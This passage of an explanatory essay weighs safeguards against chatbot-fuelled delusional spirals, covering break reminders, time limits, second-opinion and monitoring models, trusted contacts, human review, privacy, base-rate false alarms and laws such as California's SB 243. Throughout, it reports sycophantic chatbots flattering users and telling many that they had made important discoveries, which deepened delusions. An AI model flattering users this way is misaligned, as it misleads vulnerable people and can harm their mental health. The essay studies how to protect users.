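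A fresh start therefore seems most useful to someone who already has doubts and wants an honest answer. If it is forced on a user who is attached to a persona, the user could feel they have lost a companion and might spend the next hour trying to bring it back.

### Breaks and time limits

Safety researchers suggested break reminders for very long sessions before most of the known spirals began. The idea came out of a study of heavy ChatGPT users by OpenAI and MIT, which published troubling findings in March 2025. According to three employees, some at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months. OpenAI has since added what it calls gentle reminders during long sessions.

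Brooks spent 300 hours in conversation over about three weeks, or roughly 14 hours a day. A break reminder every three hours would have interrupted him around 100 times. It might have helped on the first evening. By the second week he believed that he had to warn governments about a threat to encryption, and few people who believed that would stop because a message suggested a break. No published trial has measured whether these reminders prevent or shorten spirals.

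A firm limit would be harder to ignore. In November 2025, Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended such chat for them later that month. Adults could avoid a limit by switching to another service. Limits might still help even if they change no one's mind, because lost sleep can bring on mania and several of the best-documented cases involved severe sleep loss. A pause would probably be more useful at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m., but it would also inconvenience night-shift workers and people who are awake because they are distressed, so users should be able to set the hours in advance.

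### Second opinions and peer support

Brooks asked for a reality check within the same chat about 50 times, without success. A better feature would restate the user's claim neutrally, send it to a model with no access to saved memory about the user or earlier messages, and show the user both answers. This is close to what Brooks eventually did by hand, and users wouldn't need to know that leading questions get flattering replies. The debunking experiments are only indirect evidence for this feature, since their chatbots were instructed to argue against the belief.

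A second model could also monitor the conversation as it happens. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a feasibility study, had Claude Opus 4.1 check each user message and each reply, along with everything before them, for signs of a one-sided emotional relationship. The model judged each message several times, independently. This approach is promising because the second model has not taken part in the conversation and has no earlier replies to stay consistent with. But the study tested for emotional attachment, which is different from delusion, and a method that works in a small test can still produce a very large number of false alarms in a popular service.

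**Referral to peer support** could give people in spirals the kind of help that recovery communities gave former conspiracy believers. But the Human Line is tiny, and its moderators meet each applicant on a video call. If ChatGPT recommended the group to 100,000 people and one in a hundred applied, the moderators would have 1,000 calls to make. A company that referred people there would need to help pay for the group, which would then have to protect its independence from a company that some of its members are suing. Published stories of recovery would cost much less and could reach anyone.

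### Retiring a model

Losing a chatbot persona apparently deepened the Florida man's delusion. Sensible precautions before retiring a model include giving users several weeks' notice, explaining plainly that the company is replacing software, and letting them save their conversations. The explanation should not be a farewell speech from the old model, because that would support the belief that someone is dying.

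Researchers have not tested these safeguards. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models. That might comfort some users, but it does not keep those models available for conversation. Keeping an agreeable model running indefinitely for the people most attached to it would spare them grief but prolong the risk. OpenAI made a similar choice when it restored GPT-4o.

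### Why most alarms would be false

A company can offer breaks and neutral second opinions to everyone. Other safeguards require it to identify who is in trouble, which is difficult when few people are. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Its latest published estimate, from October 2025, is that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those people (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

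| | Show signs | Do not show signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 756,000 | 11,991,600 | 12,747,600 |
| Not flagged | 84,000 | 1,187,168,400 | 1,187,252,400 |
| Total | 840,000 | 1,199,160,000 | 1,200,000,000 |

The detector would flag about 12.7 million people in a week, but only about 6% of them would be true cases, because healthy users so outnumber true cases that wrongly flagging 1% of the first group produces far more alarms than catching 90% of the second. Over a year, a healthy person with a 1% chance of a false alarm each week would have about a 41% chance of at least one, if the errors were independent. In practice, the same people would probably be wrongly flagged repeatedly, such as novelists, mystics and anyone who writes about being followed.

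The accuracy figures are invented, and 0.07% is not a measured rate of delusional spirals. If spirals were a tenth as common, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct. At the original 0.07% rate, raising the detector's specificity to 99.9% would make 39% of alarms correct, and raising it to 99.99% would make 86% correct. But that accuracy is hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 harmless users, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 harmless users without a false alarm.

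Responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the response helps one person in a spiral more than it harms 16 people who are fine. Suggesting a break easily meets this test, since it takes each of those 16 people a few seconds. Telling a user's relatives that the user may be losing touch with reality does not, because some of the 16 would face a family quarrel or a visit from the police. A company can correct a mild response the next day, but an apology could not make relatives forget such a message.

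The response should depend on how strong the evidence of a problem is and how serious the danger is. If the signal is weak, the model might change its tone or ask the user about sleep, but contacting anyone other than the user would need much stronger evidence. Immediate danger to life can justify acting on less certainty, because a missed case may be fatal.

With **opt-in safeguards for people at high risk**, a larger share of alarms would be correct. If, say, 5% of people who have already had one episode show signs in a given week, the same detector would be right in about 83% of its alarms. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) describes a preprint in which Morrin and colleagues propose a "digital safety plan" for such people. While well, and ideally with a clinician, a patient would list the themes of earlier delusions and the early signs of relapse, and give the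 AI permission to step in gently if they returned. The plan could include a message from the patient to their future self. It borrows from existing methods of relapse prevention, but the preprint doesn't test it. The woman in *You're Not Crazy* might have been a good candidate, since her delusions returned with the same theme after she lost sleep again.

### Trusted contacts

A service can arrange in advance for someone outside the conversation to hear of trouble. In OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the company announced an optional feature of this kind for adults, which works as follows:

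1. **The user chooses one adult.** That person must accept the invitation within a week.
2. **An automatic system looks for talk of self-harm.** If it detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start the conversation themselves.
3. **Trained reviewers read the conversation.** OpenAI aims to do this within an hour.
4. **The contact gets a short message.** It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encourages them to check in, but includes no quotations from the chat.

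The design addresses several of the risks. Nobody is enrolled without agreeing, the user gets a chance to speak first, and a person checks every alert. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. That is a good reason to try the feature, but OpenAI has not published evidence that the alerts prevent harm.

The contact feature would not have helped Brooks at the height of his spiral, because a theory about encryption would not trigger it. Extending it to delusions would be difficult, because reviewers can recognise a plan for suicide more easily than they can decide whether a strange business idea has become a delusion. Users can also remove their contact at any time, and someone in a spiral may come to see a sceptical brother as an enemy. A waiting period before removal would protect some people from a decision made during an episode, but it would prevent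 others from quickly removing a controlling partner. OpenAI's choice of immediate removal seems right for a general service, and a delay could be an option in a safety plan.

Teenagers' accounts have a related system that may alert parents. In *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, Chakarian (2026) covers a report that these alerts did not reach parents when they should have. Parents who expect an alert may take silence as a sign that all is well.

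### Human review

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's wider review process. Automatic systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context and decide whether to dismiss the case, ban the account or investigate further. Users can appeal a ban. If a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, which first explained the policy in August 2025, said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

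Human reviewers should make far fewer mistakes than a classifier, but they can't read 12.7 million conversations a week. At five minutes each, that would take more than a million hours, or about 27,000 people working full time. The actual team seems to be far smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

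A company of OpenAI's size can afford many more reviewers than a tiny group, and hiring them would reduce delays, but they would still need a narrow filter to keep their workload manageable. Such a filter will mostly select explicit threats and talk of suicide, so it will miss most spirals until they become emergencies. Human review can therefore guard against the worst outcomes of a spiral, but it is a poor way to interrupt one early.

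### Privacy, autonomy and lost engagement

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, partly because they expect nobody else to read them. Many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned chats for threats and might report some to the police (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). Some people will stop mentioning suicidal thoughts or hearing voices if they fear a visit from the police, so the chatbot can't direct them to help. The Stanford team that studied chat logs recommended filters that detect harmful use, but acknowledged to Stanford University that privacy concerns could be an obstacle.

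Staff review of messages poses a particular problem for people with persecutory delusions. A man who thinks strangers are monitoring him would be partly right, and a notice that staff had read his messages could strengthen his other beliefs.

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. Companies can therefore hardly argue that no human sees these conversations. Improving models is a different purpose from safety and does not justify further intrusion, but the practice does mean that users deserve a clear account of who may read what and why. An automatic system that only changes the chatbot's reply and creates no report intrudes much less than one that passes the conversation to staff.

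Adults are also entitled to hold odd beliefs and to spend their evenings as they like. Break reminders that users can dismiss and second opinions they can ignore respect that right, but locking an account because its owner believes in reincarnation does not. Letting people choose safeguards in advance, while they are well, is the strongest answer to this objection, but many people who enter a spiral have had no earlier episode to show them that they need safeguards.

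Some safeguards would reduce use and drive away customers, since many people prefer a chatbot that takes their side. But a person who pays a flat monthly fee and talks for 14 hours a day is expensive to serve, so discouraging very long sessions could save money. A service funded by advertising has more reason to keep people talking. Both kinds of company may fear losing users to a competitor that does not interrupt them, and a legal rule that applied to all companies would remove much of that fear.

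### Legal duties

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so it probably covers a general chatbot that also serves as a companion. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must have and publish a procedure for handling talk of suicide, including referral to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest taking a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

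New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users and regular reminders to both adults and minors that they are not talking to a human. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative systems that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, though it is unclear whether unintended sycophancy would count.

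None of these laws specifically requires a company to detect or interrupt a delusional spiral. Many people in spirals also don't need the reminders that a chatbot is not human. Someone who believes that an AI has become conscious already knows this. Brooks also knew that his chatbot was not human, and trusted its mathematics partly for that reason.

In December 2025, dozens of American state attorneys general addressed the problem more directly in a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits, published timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs, and direct notices to users the outputs might have harmed. The letter is not a law, but its signatories can enforce consumer protection laws and warned that companies might already be breaking some. Courts may add further duties. OpenAI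 reported in February 2026 that a court had combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that lawyers planned to file more.

If a company notified only the users whom a detector had picked out, it would run into the base-rate problem. It could instead write to everyone who had used a faulty version, explaining that the model had been too agreeable and had told many people they had made important discoveries. The company would then not be suggesting that any particular user was ill, and no employee would have to read private chats. Users would also get the kind of information that helped James and Chad Nicholls, who stopped believing when they learned that ChatGPT had said much the same to a stranger.
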